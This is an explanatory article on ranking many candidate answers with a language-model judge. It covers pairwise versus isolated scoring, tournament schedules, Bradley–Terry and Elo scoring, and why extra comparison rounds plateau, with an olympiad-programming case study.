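# LLM-as-a-judge tournaments: why extra rounds of comparison stop improving the ranking

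## Choosing the best of many answers with a model as judge

LLM-as-a-judge is the practice of having a large language model (LLM) assess a piece of writing, code or mathematics. Developers use it to compare chatbots, to filter training data, and to pick the best of many answers, perhaps thousands, that a model has produced for one problem. Often the judge looks at two answers at a time, and the answers are ranked by how many wins they have, roughly as in a chess tournament. The competing answers are called candidates. A comparison is one judge call on two candidates, and a round is a set of comparisons that includes every remaining candidate once. The first few rounds usually improve the ranking. Later rounds stop improving it, often while the pool still contains a better answer than the leader. The plateau is the level of ranking quality at which improvement stops.

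### Why systems sample many answers

A language model picks each word partly at random, so two attempts at the same problem can differ, and one may be right where the other is wrong. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, at least one of N independent attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N, since all N fail with probability (1 − p)^N. Averaged over the problems of a benchmark, p gives pass@1 and 1 − (1 − p)^N gives pass@N. With p = 0.2, sixteen attempts contain a correct one about 97% of the time. Evaluators rarely know p. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) sets out the usual estimate, which takes n attempts of which c are correct and computes 1 − C(n − c, N)/C(n, N), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to pick b things from a. This is the share of all possible draws of N attempts from the n that include a correct one.

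Even very strong models score much higher on pass@5 than on pass@1. *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues, 2026) reports a gain of 13.0 percentage points for GPT-6 Astra and 20.9 for Claude Fable 5.1 on Terminal-Bench 4, a benchmark of command-line tasks. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) pooled the attempts of every system on the leaderboard of an earlier version, Terminal-Bench V2, and found that at least one attempt had succeeded on 98.9% of the tasks.

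Pass@N, however, gives credit for a correct answer anywhere in the pool, and a user wants one answer. Selection accuracy measures how often the chosen candidate is correct. Picking at random gives a selection accuracy equal to pass@1 on average, and a perfect judge would reach pass@N, so the difference between the two is the most a judge can add. Buvanesh and colleagues measured selection accuracy with GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, on programming-contest problems from the LiveCodeBench benchmark. They chose answers using a tournament method that Singh, Li and colleagues (2026) introduced in *V1*, and ran it until its accuracy stopped rising. Going from 8 candidates to 128 raised selection accuracy modestly, but the gap to pass@N grew from roughly 5 points to 11 because the judge failed to pick out correct answers in the larger pools.

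### When there is no key, no test suite and no useful vote

Unlike benchmark builders, a system in ordinary use has no answer key, since people mostly ask questions they don't know the answers to. For code, a test suite can serve as the key, but the examples in a problem statement tend to be few and small, so a program can pass them all and still be wrong or far too slow.

When answers are short and directly comparable, like the final number in a mathematics problem, the system can take a vote and return the most frequent one. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) reports that voting is near-perfect when correct attempts form the majority of the sample. It is less reliable when they do not. On Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, the vote was wrong on 24.7% of the problems whose samples contained both correct and incorrect answers.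 Voting usually doesn't work for programs, proofs or essays, because two good ones are rarely identical.

Buvanesh and colleagues give a case from a 2025 mathematics contest, HMMT. Positive numbers x, y and z satisfy

x^(log₂ yz) = 2⁸·3⁴, y^(log₂ zx) = 2⁹·3⁶, z^(log₂ xy) = 2⁵·3¹⁰,

and the task is to find the smallest possible value of xyz. One solution is x = 4, y = 8, z = 18, with product 576. Replacing each number by its reciprocal flips the sign of every logarithm and leaves all three equations true, so 1/4, 1/8 and 1/18 also work, and the smallest product is 1/576. GPT-OSS-20B made 128 attempts. In 45 of them it found 1/576, and in 67 it answered 576, the error being an assumption that the numbers must exceed 1. A majority vote returns 576 here, and drawing more attempts from the same model would only make that result firmer.

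What remains is to have something read the candidates. Very often that is the same model that wrote them, an arrangement known as self-verification.

### One judge call

A judge call is an ordinary request to a language model, which has only its training and the prompt to work from. In their prompt for programming problems, Singh and colleagues first tell the judge to act as an expert code reviewer. They ask it to analyse the requirements, trace each solution mentally on test cases, including edge cases, and prefer the more robust program if both look correct. The problem statement comes next, followed by two programs labelled Solution A and Solution B. The prompt ends with the reply format, which is step-by-step reasoning followed by a whole-number score from 1 to 10 for each solution, with each score in its own tags. A 10 means correct and robust, a 5 means borderline and a 1 means incorrect.

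The judge model writes its reasoning and a score for each program. A script reads the scores from their tags and records a win for the program with the higher one, so a 9 for A and a 6 for B is a win for A. A tie counts as half a win for each. Nobody runs either program. In the mathematics version, the judge must grade only the final answer and give no credit for elegance.

*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tested whether small models judge more accurately when they reason before giving a verdict. Three models from the Qwen 3 family judged pairs of answers, with and without explicit reasoning, where the better answer was already known. Reasoning raised accuracy by about 10 percentage points for less than twice the computation. Even with reasoning, the smallest model scored below 50% on the hard chat pairs, which is worse than chance.

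A pair is judged more than once because the verdict can change between calls. The judge's reply is as random as any other language model output, so the first call may score two programs 9 and 6, and the second may score them 7 and 8. Showing the programs in the opposite order may also change the verdict (position bias).

### Why the judge sees two candidates at once

It would be simpler to have the judge score each candidate separately, then return the one with the highest score. Sixteen candidates would need only 16 calls, whereas there are 120 possible pairs to compare.

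The weakness of this plan is that the prompt for each isolated call doesn't indicate how good the other candidates are or what marks they received. An 8 in one call and a 9 in the next therefore need not mean that the second candidate is better. Singh and colleagues describe this as the lack of a common scale. They draw on the statistics of choice, where preference data determine how items compare with one another but not their absolute level. For language models, this is closer to an analogy than a proof, but the problem it predicts is easy to find.

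Model judges' scores cluster on a few values. In *The Format is the Filter*, Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026) had three judges score 15,406 chatbot responses from 0 to 100. Between 75% and nearly 100% of the scores, depending on the judge, were multiples of five, and the spread of scores was equivalent to only 7 to 12 equally used levels. With about four responses per prompt, two or more tied for the top score in 40% to 47% of prompts, so a system that returns the highest-scoring response would have to choose among them at random.

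One problem from the V1 study shows how marking answers one by one can fail. The task was to assign to each group in a list the first element that divides the group's size. Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, wrote 16 programs, 4 of them correct, and then marked each one separately. Twelve programs received 10 out of 10, but nine of those were wrong, and one of the correct programs got a 3. Choosing at random among the top marks would have found a correct program 3 times in 12, the same odds as choosing from the whole pool, so the marks did not improve the odds. The system took the first candidate on the list, a brute-force program that gives the right output on small examples but runs out of time on large ones. When the same model judged the programs in pairs, the winner was a correct program that searches through divisors and is much faster. Putting both programs in one prompt lets the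 model compare their speed.

The same thing happened with the HMMT problem. One of the attempts that answered 576 got 10 out of 10 in 19 of 20 evaluations where the judge saw it alone. In 20 more evaluations, Buvanesh and colleagues showed it to the judge with three other attempts, chosen at random each time, and it got a 1 or a 2 in 17 of them. In a call they reproduce, one of the other attempts answered 1/576, and the judge's reasoning starts from this disagreement and then checks whether numbers below 1 are allowed.

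The gain is smaller across a whole benchmark, but still considerable. On CodeContests, a set of 165 competitive programming problems, GPT-OSS-20B wrote 16 candidates per problem and judged them itself. Isolated scoring selected a correct program for 109 problems (66.06%), and pairwise judging for 121 (73.33%). Both methods chose from the same candidates but used different numbers of judge calls, so part of the gain could come from the extra calls. Singh and colleagues controlled for this in a second comparison by giving Qwen3-4B-Instruct 64 calls in total for writing and judging. It used them either to write 32 candidates and score each one once, or to write 16 candidates and make 48 comparisons. Average accuracy on the coding benchmarks was about 33% with isolated scoring and 45% with pairwise comparisons.

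In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 judge 7,000 pairs of chatbot responses, both by scoring each response in isolation and by comparing the two directly. The isolated scores tied on 59.8% of the pairs, and direct comparison tied on 3.9%. On the 3,662 pairs where the isolated scores tied but the reference labels favoured one response, direct comparison nearly always named a winner and was right 78.5% of the time. So the judge could often tell apart responses that the scoring scale had left tied. When diagnosing a plateau, a tie in the scores is therefore weak evidence that the judge can't distinguish the responses.

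Pairwise judging does not always beat isolated scoring. It did worse in a stricter test by Landesberg, which used four candidates, compared every pair and counted all tokens. Singh and colleagues also report a case where their own pairwise method failed. Isolated scoring gave all 16 programs for one problem 10 out of 10, and it returned the only correct one just because that program was first on the list. The pairwise tournament ranked the same program last. Comparison brings out small differences between answers, and some of them have nothing to do with correctness.

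Comparing every pair also quickly becomes a lot of work, since 128 candidates make 8,128 pairs. Tournaments therefore compare only some pairs, and V1 gives priority to pairs of candidates with similar records so far.

### What could make further judging useless

After many rounds of a tournament, another ten may change nothing, even though the leader is still wrong on many problems whose pools contain a correct answer. More judging might have stopped helping because random error has already averaged out, because the judge consistently favors the wrong answers, or because it can't distinguish better answers from worse ones.

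Buvanesh and colleagues define the misranking probability, p, for a pair of candidates, one correct and one incorrect. It is the chance that a run of the entire scoring procedure places the incorrect candidate level with or above the correct one. They split p into the squared bias, p², and the variance, p(1 − p), which measures how much the order changes from run to run. The variance is 0.09 whether p is 0.1 or 0.9, so a procedure that usually misranks the pair can be as consistent as one that usually ranks it correctly.

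Random error, or noise, is the part of a judge's error that changes from call to call on the same inputs. If the judge favours the correct candidate on average, averaging over more calls makes the probability p of a wrong verdict fall towards 0.

Consistent error, or bias, is a preference for the worse candidate that the judge repeats across calls. Averaging makes this error worse because it removes the occasional correct verdict and pushes p towards 1. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) describes the same problem as a lack of independence between calls: a judge fooled once by an answer is likely to be fooled by it again, so a second call adds less new evidence than it seems to.

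When a judge cannot tell which of two answers is better, it has no preference between them, but it may still name a winner every time because the prompt requires one. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, describes judges that give two answers almost equal scores in isolation but keep switching when forced to choose between them. For such a pair, the probability p that the judge picks a given answer stays near one half however many calls the system makes.

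Averaging out the noise explains why the curve flattens, but not why it flattens below pass@N. That shortfall also requires pairs that the judge consistently gets wrong or cannot decide, or a schedule that never matches the right candidates. A single finished tournament does not distinguish these causes, since each can leave a wrong answer on top. Repeating a long tournament from the start is more informative, because the same wrong answer tends to win again if the judge's errors are consistent, while the winner keeps changing if the judge cannot tell the answers apart.

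The ceiling is the best selection accuracy that a given judge can reach with unlimited calls on the same inputs. It cannot exceed pass@N and is usually lower. An observed plateau may lie below the ceiling, for instance when the schedule has dropped a good candidate after one unlucky comparison. Changing the inputs may change the ceiling, for example by adding the output of running the two programs to the prompt.

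## Tournament schedules and the rules that turn wins into a ranking

A tournament has a schedule, which decides which candidates meet, and a scoring rule, which turns the verdicts into a ranking. The two choices are mostly separate, since the same scoring rule can work for a knockout or a league. Both affect how good the final ranking can get, because a schedule can drop the best candidate early and a scoring rule can undervalue a candidate that happened to meet strong opponents. The counts below are for a pool of 128 candidates, the size Buvanesh and colleagues used in their main selection experiments.

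### Full and partial round robins

In a full round robin, every candidate meets every other candidate once. That takes N(N − 1)/2 comparisons, or 8,128 for N = 128. Each round pairs off the whole pool in 64 comparisons, so the full schedule takes 127 rounds. Showing the judge each pair in both orders to guard against position bias doubles the total to 16,256 calls. Every candidate faces the same opponents, so none gains from drawing weaker ones. Researchers mostly run full round robins on small pools, as a reference for schedules that use fewer comparisons.

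A partial round robin keeps only some of the rounds. The simplest version shuffles the list of candidates, compares the first with the second, the third with the fourth and so on, then shuffles again for the next round. Each round takes 64 calls. After ten rounds, the judge has made 640 comparisons, about 8% of the full set, and each candidate has met about ten opponents. The two best candidates have probably not met, so their order depends on how each did against the rest, and one of them may have had weaker opponents.

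### Knockout

A knockout also starts from a shuffled list, but the loser of each comparison leaves the tournament. The 128 candidates become 64, then 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. This takes 127 calls, because each comparison removes one candidate and only one remains at the end. If a round has an odd number of candidates, one of them advances without a comparison.

A knockout finds a winner with as few calls as any pairwise schedule, but a single loss eliminates even the best candidate. If the judge prefers that candidate to any opponent 90% of the time, its chance of winning the seven comparisons it needs is 0.9⁷, or about 48%. A knockout also gives little information about the other candidates, since half of them are compared only once.

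*SEAL* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a seeded knockout to rank eight language models whose benchmark scores are almost tied. For each task, one judge call sorts the eight outputs into rough tiers, and the bracket then keeps the likely leaders apart in the early rounds. Between rounds, further calls make the judge's checklist more specific, because the remaining outputs are harder to tell apart. The method needed 11.89 calls per task on average, against 28 for a full round robin. Its final rankings had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 1.00 with the round robin's, where 1 means the same order. However, a model judge also decided the round robin, so an error that occurs in both tournaments does not lower this correlation.

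### Swiss pairing in V1-Infer

Large chess events often use the Swiss system, in which everyone plays in every round against an opponent with a similar score. V1-Infer, the tournament procedure of Singh and colleagues, adapts this system and adds a preliminary phase.

The preliminary phase, called coverage, gives every candidate at least two opponents. All candidates start with a score of 0.5, and the first pairs are random. The procedure then takes the candidates that still have fewer than two opponents, starting with those that have the fewest, and matches each with the available new opponent whose current score is closest. Without this phase, a small budget could leave some candidates with a single unlucky comparison, or with none.

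The refinement phase uses the rest of the budget. At the start of each round, the procedure sorts the candidates by score and works down the list from the top. For each candidate that has no opponent yet in this round, it looks at the next eight places and picks the available candidate with the smallest difference in score. It favors a new opponent only to break ties, so the same two candidates can meet again. The pairs change from round to round as the scores change.

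Singh and colleagues set the budget at N, 2N or 3N comparisons, where N is the number of candidates. Coverage gives every candidate two opponents, which takes about N comparisons because each comparison involves two candidates. The smallest budget therefore leaves almost no comparisons for refinement. With the largest, a pool of 128 candidates gets 384 comparisons, enough for two rounds of coverage and four of refinement.

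Matching similar candidates avoids comparisons with predictable results, which add little information. Singh and colleagues got better results this way than with random opponents, although a judge is likely to be least consistent on close pairs.

### The pivot tournament

Kwok and colleagues compare every candidate with a few strong ones, which they call pivots. To find the pivots, they arrange the N candidates in a random circle and have the judge compare each one with the next. This ring pass takes N calls. Every candidate appears once in the first position and once in the second, so a general preference for one position cancels out on average. The k candidates with the best results become the pivots. In the pivot rounds, the judge compares each remaining candidate with every pivot, and the pivots with one another.

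Counting repeated pairs, the total number of calls is N + k(N − k) + k(k − 1)/2. With 128 candidates and two pivots, this is 128 + 252 + 1 = 381. The algorithm skips pairs that have already met in the ring, so it actually makes 377 or 378 calls.

The calls are spread very unevenly. Each pivot meets all 127 other candidates, while most of the others have only four comparisons, two in the ring and two against the pivots. A strong candidate can miss the pivot set after one bad verdict in the ring. It stays in the tournament but has fewer comparisons in which to recover.

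A win in this tournament is a fraction. A language model assigns a probability to each score it might write, and Kwok and colleagues use these probabilities to compute an expected score, R, which they rescale to lie between 0 and 1. Candidate i then receives credit of

1 / (1 + e^−(R_i − R_j))

for its comparison with candidate j, and j receives the rest. Since the two scores can differ by at most 1, the credit always lies between 0.27 and 0.73. The winner is the candidate with the highest average credit per comparison.

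Kwok and colleagues tested the schedule on 89 Terminal-Bench V2 tasks with 20 attempts each. A single attempt succeeded 52.64% of the time. A full round robin raised this to 67.42% with 13,111 comparisons in total. Nine pivots reached 67.13% with 9,630 comparisons, and three pivots reached 66.17% with 4,723. Three pivots therefore used nearly two-thirds fewer comparisons than the full round robin and solved only about one fewer task out of 89.

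### Random groups scored together

SCORPIO, the method that Buvanesh and colleagues propose, shuffles the pool, divides it into groups of four and has the judge rate each group's four candidates in one call. For a pool of 128, a round takes 32 calls. Each round starts with a new shuffle, so earlier results don't affect later groups. After M rounds, the method averages each candidate's M ratings instead of counting wins, and returns the candidate with the highest average.

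A group of four contains six pairs, so one round covers 192 pairs in 32 calls, whereas pairwise judging covers 64 pairs in 64 calls. Agrawal, Nguyen and Kiela, in *Principled Zero-shot Ranking Agents with Tournament Graphs*, use the same arithmetic to rank documents for search. Ranking k documents in one call gives k(k − 1)/2 pairwise preferences. Their method also infers some preferences without another call. If X ranks above Y in one group and Y ranks above Z in another, it places X above Z. This inference fails when preferences form a cycle, so the method puts the documents in the cycle in the same tier.

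Calls with larger groups are longer, so counting calls overstates the saving. The judge reads each candidate once per round whether the groups have two members or four. Larger groups save only the repeated problem statement and some of the judge's written reasoning. Buvanesh and colleagues therefore compared methods by the price of all the tokens, including those used to write the candidates. With GPT-OSS-20B as both writer and judge, SCORPIO's best accuracy on the HMMT mathematics problems was 8 percentage points above the pivot tournament's. On LiveCodeBench, it matched the pivot tournament's accuracy at about two-thirds of the cost.

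| Schedule, N = 128 | Judge calls | Opponents per candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Full round robin | 8,128 | 127 |
| Random pairs | 64 per round | 1 per round |
| Knockout | 127 | 1 to 7 |
| V1-Infer, largest budget | 384 | about 6, with possible rematches |
| Pivot tournament, two pivots | up to 381 | 127 for a pivot, about 4 for the others |
| SCORPIO, groups of four | 32 per round | 3 per round |

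The schedules also differ in how long a user has to wait. In a full round robin, or with random pairs or groups, no comparison depends on the result of another, so all the calls can run at once given enough hardware. In a pivot tournament, the remaining comparisons can't start until the ring pass finishes. A knockout of 128 candidates has seven rounds that must run in order, and V1-Infer recomputes its pairs after every round.

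### Counting and weighting wins

The simplest scoring rule adds up a candidate's wins, counting each tie as half a win. Dividing this total by the candidate's number of comparisons gives a win rate, which can be used to rank candidates that have had different numbers of comparisons.

A plain win rate treats a 10 against a 1 in the same way as a 7 against a 6. V1-Infer gives more weight to clear wins. If the judge rates candidates i and j at r_i and r_j on its scale from 1 to 10, their comparison has the weight

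w_ij = max(|r_i − r_j| / 9, 0.1),

and the score of candidate i is

μ_i = Σ_j w_ij v_ij / Σ_j w_ij,

where the sums run over its opponents and v_ij is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. The largest possible difference, 9 points, gives a weight of 1. A difference of one point gives 0.11. Because the ratings are whole numbers, the minimum of 0.1 only ever applies to ties, which would otherwise have no weight at all.

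The weights can change a ranking a lot. A candidate that wins one comparison by 10 to 1 and loses nine by 7 to 8 has a win rate of 0.1 but a weighted score of 0.5, because the nine narrow losses together weigh as much as the one big win. Weighting by margin is sensible if the judge is more likely to be right when the difference in ratings is large. If the judge sometimes favors the wrong candidate by a large margin, weighting gives that error more influence.

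Neither rule adjusts for opponent strength. This does no harm in a full round robin. In a pivot tournament, pivots mostly face ordinary candidates, while ordinary candidates face pivots in about half of their comparisons, so the two groups' averages are not directly comparable. Swiss pairing has a similar effect, because a candidate that does well meets stronger opponents in the next round.

### Bradley–Terry and Elo

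The Bradley–Terry model, a standard model in the statistics of paired comparisons, does adjust for opponents. It gives each candidate i a strength θ_i and assumes that

P(i beats j) = e^θ_i / (e^θ_i + e^θ_j).

Two candidates of equal strength each win half the time. If W_ij is the number of times that i beat j, the likelihood of the results is, up to a constant,

L(θ) = ∏_{i<j} P(i beats j)^W_ij × P(j beats i)^W_ji.

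Fitting the model means finding the strengths that make this product as large as possible. The logarithm of the likelihood is concave, so standard methods can find the maximum efficiently (Huang, Sun and Yang, 2026, *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs*). Adding the same number to every strength doesn't change the likelihood, so researchers usually fix one strength, or the sum of all of them, at zero.

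The formula does not allow for ties. One common fix is to count a tie as half a win for each side. The Davidson model, which Huang and colleagues also describe, instead adds a third term, ν√(e^θ_i e^θ_j), to the denominator and makes the chance of a tie proportional to that term. A larger ν makes ties more likely, and ν = 0 gives the original model.

The model makes two strong assumptions. One number per candidate must be enough to predict every comparison, which rules out lasting cycles. The comparisons must also be independent once the strengths are known, because the likelihood multiplies their probabilities. Repeated calls to a model judge can violate this independence, and the fit then counts ten copies of one mistake as ten separate pieces of evidence.

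A short tournament can also leave a candidate unbeaten, in which case the likelihood keeps rising as the candidate's strength goes to infinity, and no finite estimate is best. This always happens to the winner of a single knockout. *Arena-Lite* (Son, Oh and colleagues), which ranks language models rather than individual answers, avoids the problem by pooling many knockouts. It runs a knockout with a fresh random bracket for each prompt and fits one Bradley–Terry model to all the results. With n models, this takes n − 1 comparisons per prompt, one fewer than comparing every model with a fixed reference model. The resulting rankings agreed more closely with Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on human votes, than rankings from the reference-model method did.

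The rules can produce different rankings from the same comparisons. Suppose a judge made 18 comparisons among four candidates, six for each of three pairs. A beat B five times, B beat C four times, and C beat D five times. No other pairs were compared.

| Candidate | Wins | Comparisons | Win rate | Bradley–Terry strength, e^θ | Elo scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 6 | 83% | 50 | 1,680 |
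| B | 5 | 12 | 42% | 10 | 1,400 |
| C | 7 | 12 | 58% | 5 | 1,280 |
| D | 1 | 6 | 17% | 1 | 1,000 |

C comes first by number of wins, mainly because it played twice as often as A. Ranking by win rate corrects for this and puts A first. It still places C above B, even though B won four of the six comparisons between them, because B played its other six against A, the strongest candidate, while C played its other six against D, the weakest.

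The Bradley–Terry strengths are easy to compute here because the candidates form a chain. For each pair that met, the ratio of their strengths equals the ratio of their wins against each other. If D's strength is set to 1, C's is 5, B's is 10, and A's is 50, so the ranking is A, B, C, D. The model also gives probabilities for pairs that never met, such as a 91% chance that A beats C (50/(50 + 5)).

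At the best fit, the model predicts as many wins for each candidate as it actually has, and these strengths meet that condition. For B, the prediction is 6 × 10/60 + 6 × 10/15 = 5. In a full round robin, where all candidates have the same opponents, Bradley–Terry therefore produces the same order as a simple win count, so the extra work is useful only when the schedules differ.

Elo ratings express the same strengths on a different scale. The chance that i beats j is 1/(1 + 10^((R_j − R_i)/400)), so a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. An Elo rating equals θ multiplied by 400/ln 10, or about 174, plus any constant that is the same for every player. The last column of the table shows these ratings, with the constant chosen so that D's rating is 1,000.

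The original Elo system updates ratings after each game instead of fitting all the results together. It moves both players' ratings by an amount that depends on how surprising the result was, so the final ratings depend on the order of the games. This suits chess players, who improve and decline. Candidate answers do not change during a tournament, so the order of comparisons is arbitrary, and fitting all the comparisons at once keeps that order from affecting the ratings.

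### What another round adds

Judging the same pair a second time, ideally in the opposite order, helps average out noise and position bias in the verdict on that pair, but it provides no direct evidence about how either candidate compares with the other 126. After a full round robin, every further call repeats a pair that has already been judged.

Comparing a candidate with a new opponent provides evidence about its place in the whole pool and reduces the effect of errors specific to one pair. If the judge always prefers a certain wrong program to the correct one, that verdict is decisive after the correct program has had two comparisons but matters much less after twenty. New opponents do not help a correct program that the judge underrates against nearly everything. With random pairs in a pool of 128, a candidate that has met ten opponents has only an 8% chance of a rematch in the next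 round. In a pool of 16, each candidate has only 15 possible opponents, so new ones run out much sooner.

In a knockout, each round compares half as many candidates as the one before, and the last round is a single call comparing two candidates. Later rounds cannot bring back a candidate that lost early. A system with calls to spare can run a second bracket from a new shuffle, which gives every candidate another chance, or it can judge each pair several times.

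*Knockout LLM Assessment* (Sandan, Dinh and Niehues, 2025) tested whether the judge's scores become more accurate for answers that advance in a bracket. The method grades each answer by averaging its scores over all its comparisons. On university exam questions, these grades correlated with expert grades at 0.56 for answers that survived the first round and 0.48 for answers eliminated in it. On machine translations, the result was reversed, with 0.15 for the survivors and 0.23 for the others. The cause is hard to identify because the two groups contain different answers. The surviving translations may be closer in quality, which tends to lower correlations.

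The natural way to use more judge calls in a pivot tournament is to add a pivot. Going from two pivots to three adds at most 125 calls for a pool of 128 and gives all the candidates one more shared opponent. Another refinement round in V1-Infer takes 64 calls and mostly re-examines candidates that are already close in the ranking.

The test by Kwok and colleagues on Terminal-Bench V2 also included V1-Infer at larger budgets than its designers had used. With N = 20 attempts per task, its accuracy was 64.64% at N comparisons, 65.62% at 3N, 65.85% at 5N and 65.53% at 7N. At 7N, each attempt had been in 14 comparisons on average, with only 19 possible opponents. Raising the budget from 3N to 7N barely changed accuracy, although the full round robin on the same attempts did about two points better. The schedule may not fully explain that gap, because the two methods also score comparisons differently.

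## The olympiad programming experiment in which ten rounds were enough

A similar levelling-off appeared in a tournament with hundreds of entrants instead of 20. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) at the chip company NVIDIA wanted a gold-medal score at a programming olympiad from a model that anyone can download. They used a tournament to choose which of the model's programs to submit. The olympiad score rose as each entrant got more comparisons, but largely stopped rising after ten. They suggest that the limits of model judges may be the reason. They may be right, but the experiment is weak evidence for it, because the score can stay level while the ranking improves.

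The contest was the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), an annual competition for secondary-school students. In 2025 it had six problems worth 100 points each, divided into 39 subtasks in total. Some subtasks allow slow or partial solutions, and others require a complete and efficient algorithm. Contestants can submit up to 50 programs per problem. A grader runs each program on hidden tests under time and memory limits, and a contestant's score on each subtask is their best from any submission.

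### From 5,000 programs to a ranked list

The method, GenCluster, treats each subtask as a separate problem. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, wrote 5,000 C++ programs for each subtask, or 195,000 in all. Of the four open models the team tried, it was the only one that produced programs good enough to score a gold medal in 5,000 attempts per subtask.

Many of those candidate programs do the same thing, so GenCluster groups them before any judging. The model writes 100 programs that generate random test inputs and 100 validators that check whether an input obeys the rules of the subtask. An input counts as valid if at least 75% of the validators accept it. GenCluster runs every candidate on 100 valid inputs and puts candidates with identical outputs into one cluster. This needs no answer key because the outputs are only compared with each other. If the programs in a cluster print nothing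 on some input, for example because they crash, GenCluster deletes the whole cluster.

Increasing the number of test inputs from 5 to 100 split the pool more finely, raising the average number of clusters per subtask from about 450 to roughly 650. The estimates below use 600 as a round figure.

GenCluster represents each cluster with the program that the model reasoned about longest before writing it. Each representative is compared with ten randomly chosen opponents. The judge scores both programs from 0 to 10 and must name the better one, so there are no ties. GenCluster shuffles the order of the two programs so each representative appears first in about half of its comparisons, then ranks the clusters by number of wins. This is a partial round robin with a plain win count, as described in the previous section. For 600 clusters, ten rounds take 3,000 comparisons, which is less than 2% of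 the 179,700 possible pairs.

Even so, the judging used about as many tokens as writing the programs, which took about 7.3 billion. Each round used roughly 0.7 billion tokens, so a thirty-round tournament would use three times as many as writing all the programs.

In the last step, GenCluster uses the 50 submissions. It starts with the final subtask of a problem, usually the hardest, and goes through the clusters in ranked order, submitting one program from each. If it returns to a cluster, it submits the program with the next-longest reasoning. Once a subtask has full marks, GenCluster moves on to another. It uses the grader's results for nothing else, so the model never writes a new program in response to them.

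### What the tournament added

GenCluster scored 446.75 out of 600, about ten points more than the best silver medallist. Samadi and colleagues also tried simpler ways of choosing from the same 5,000 programs per subtask, under the same limit on submissions.

| Way of choosing | IOI 2025 score |
|---|---|
| Longest reasoning, no clusters | 277.36 |
| Largest clusters first | 299.87 |
| Random programs, no clusters | 300.10 |
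| Majority vote over outputs | 314.22 |
| Tournament, random representatives | 406.49 |
| Tournament, ranked by average score | 441.11 |
| Tournament, ranked by wins | 446.75 |

The majority vote treats each program's output on a test input as one vote and favours clusters whose outputs have the most votes. It scored only 14 points more than random choice, probably because correct programs are rare on the hard subtasks. The tournament scored over 130 points more than the vote. Although its ranking stops improving after ten rounds, the model judge is far better than majority voting at telling good programs from bad ones on these problems.

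Submitting the programs with the longest reasoning from the whole pool did worse than choosing at random. But within a cluster, choosing a representative with long reasoning gave a result 40 points better than choosing one at random. Samadi and colleagues take this as a sign that longer reasoning goes with correctness among programs that behave alike. The judge sees only the finished code, not the reasoning.

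The team also varied the number of candidates. For each pool size, they compared the submitted score with the score that unlimited submissions would have earned, which is the most a perfect selector could achieve.

| Programs per subtask | Submitted score | Score with unlimited submissions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 332.27 | 335.45 | 3.18 |
| 100 | 339.15 | 351.31 | 12.16 |
| 500 | 374.69 | 398.86 | 24.17 |
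| 1,000 | 418.07 | 442.21 | 24.14 |
| 5,000 | 446.75 | 499.51 | 52.76 |

With 50 programs per subtask, selection lost almost no points. Increasing the pool from 1,000 to 5,000 programs per subtask raised the best score achievable from it by 57 points but raised GenCluster's submitted score by only 29, so selection lost about half of the gain. Buvanesh and colleagues found the same pattern with other problems and a smaller model.

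### Why the score may flatten after ten rounds

Samadi and colleagues repeated the tournament on the pool of 5,000 with different numbers of comparisons per cluster, up to 30, to see how many rounds it needs. One comparison was clearly too few. The score rose up to about ten and then changed little. They write that the saturation "may reflect inherent limitations of the LLM-as-a-judge paradigm". On this reading, ten rounds are enough to establish how the judge ranks the clusters, and further rounds only reproduce that ranking.

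The IOI score reflects only some improvements in a ranking. If GenCluster split its 300 submissions evenly among 39 subtasks, each would get seven or eight. Suppose the best cluster for one subtask is sixth after ten rounds and first after thirty. GenCluster submits a program from it either way, so the score doesn't change. If the best cluster for another subtask climbs from 60th to 20th, the ranking is much better, but the score still doesn't change because the submissions run out before reaching that cluster. The score changes only when a useful cluster crosses the cut-off. The real cut-off varies, because easy subtasks use few submissions and leave more for the others. A program written for one subtask can also earn points on another, which makes the score even less sensitive to the order.

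The results of the ten-round tournament show how forgiving the score is. The team checked where the best program for each subtask ended up. Its cluster came first for 17 of the 39 subtasks, in the top five for 25, in the top ten for 28 and in the top 50 for 35. So the first choice was the best available in fewer than half of the subtasks, and yet GenCluster collected 89% of the points that unlimited submissions would have earned. For a system that has to return a single program, 17 of 39 would be the figure that matters, and how that figure changes between ten rounds and thirty is a question the IOI score cannot answer. (It is also hard to compare with chance, since on an easy subtask many clusters may share the top score.)

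The order may still have been improving after ten rounds. Ten comparisons without ties allow only eleven win totals, so many of the 600 clusters have the same total. Ten results also leave a cluster's true win rate uncertain, with a standard error of up to 16 percentage points. Twenty more comparisons would separate some of the tied clusters and correct the positions of some that chance had misplaced. But most of these corrections would be well above or well below the cut-off, where they would not change which clusters are selected.

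The results also depend on luck in the run as a whole. For smaller pools, Samadi and colleagues could draw repeated samples from their 5,000 programs and average the results, but they had only one full pool. A subtask is worth about 15 points on average, more than GenCluster's lead over the best silver medallist, so one extra success or failure could hide a small upward trend after the tenth round or create a false one. In *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026) ran a later system five times on the 2026 problems and got scores from 495.0 to 545.8. That system works differently, so its range does not carry over to GenCluster, but it gives some reason to be cautious about differences of a few points, including the 5.64 points between ranking by wins and ranking by average score.

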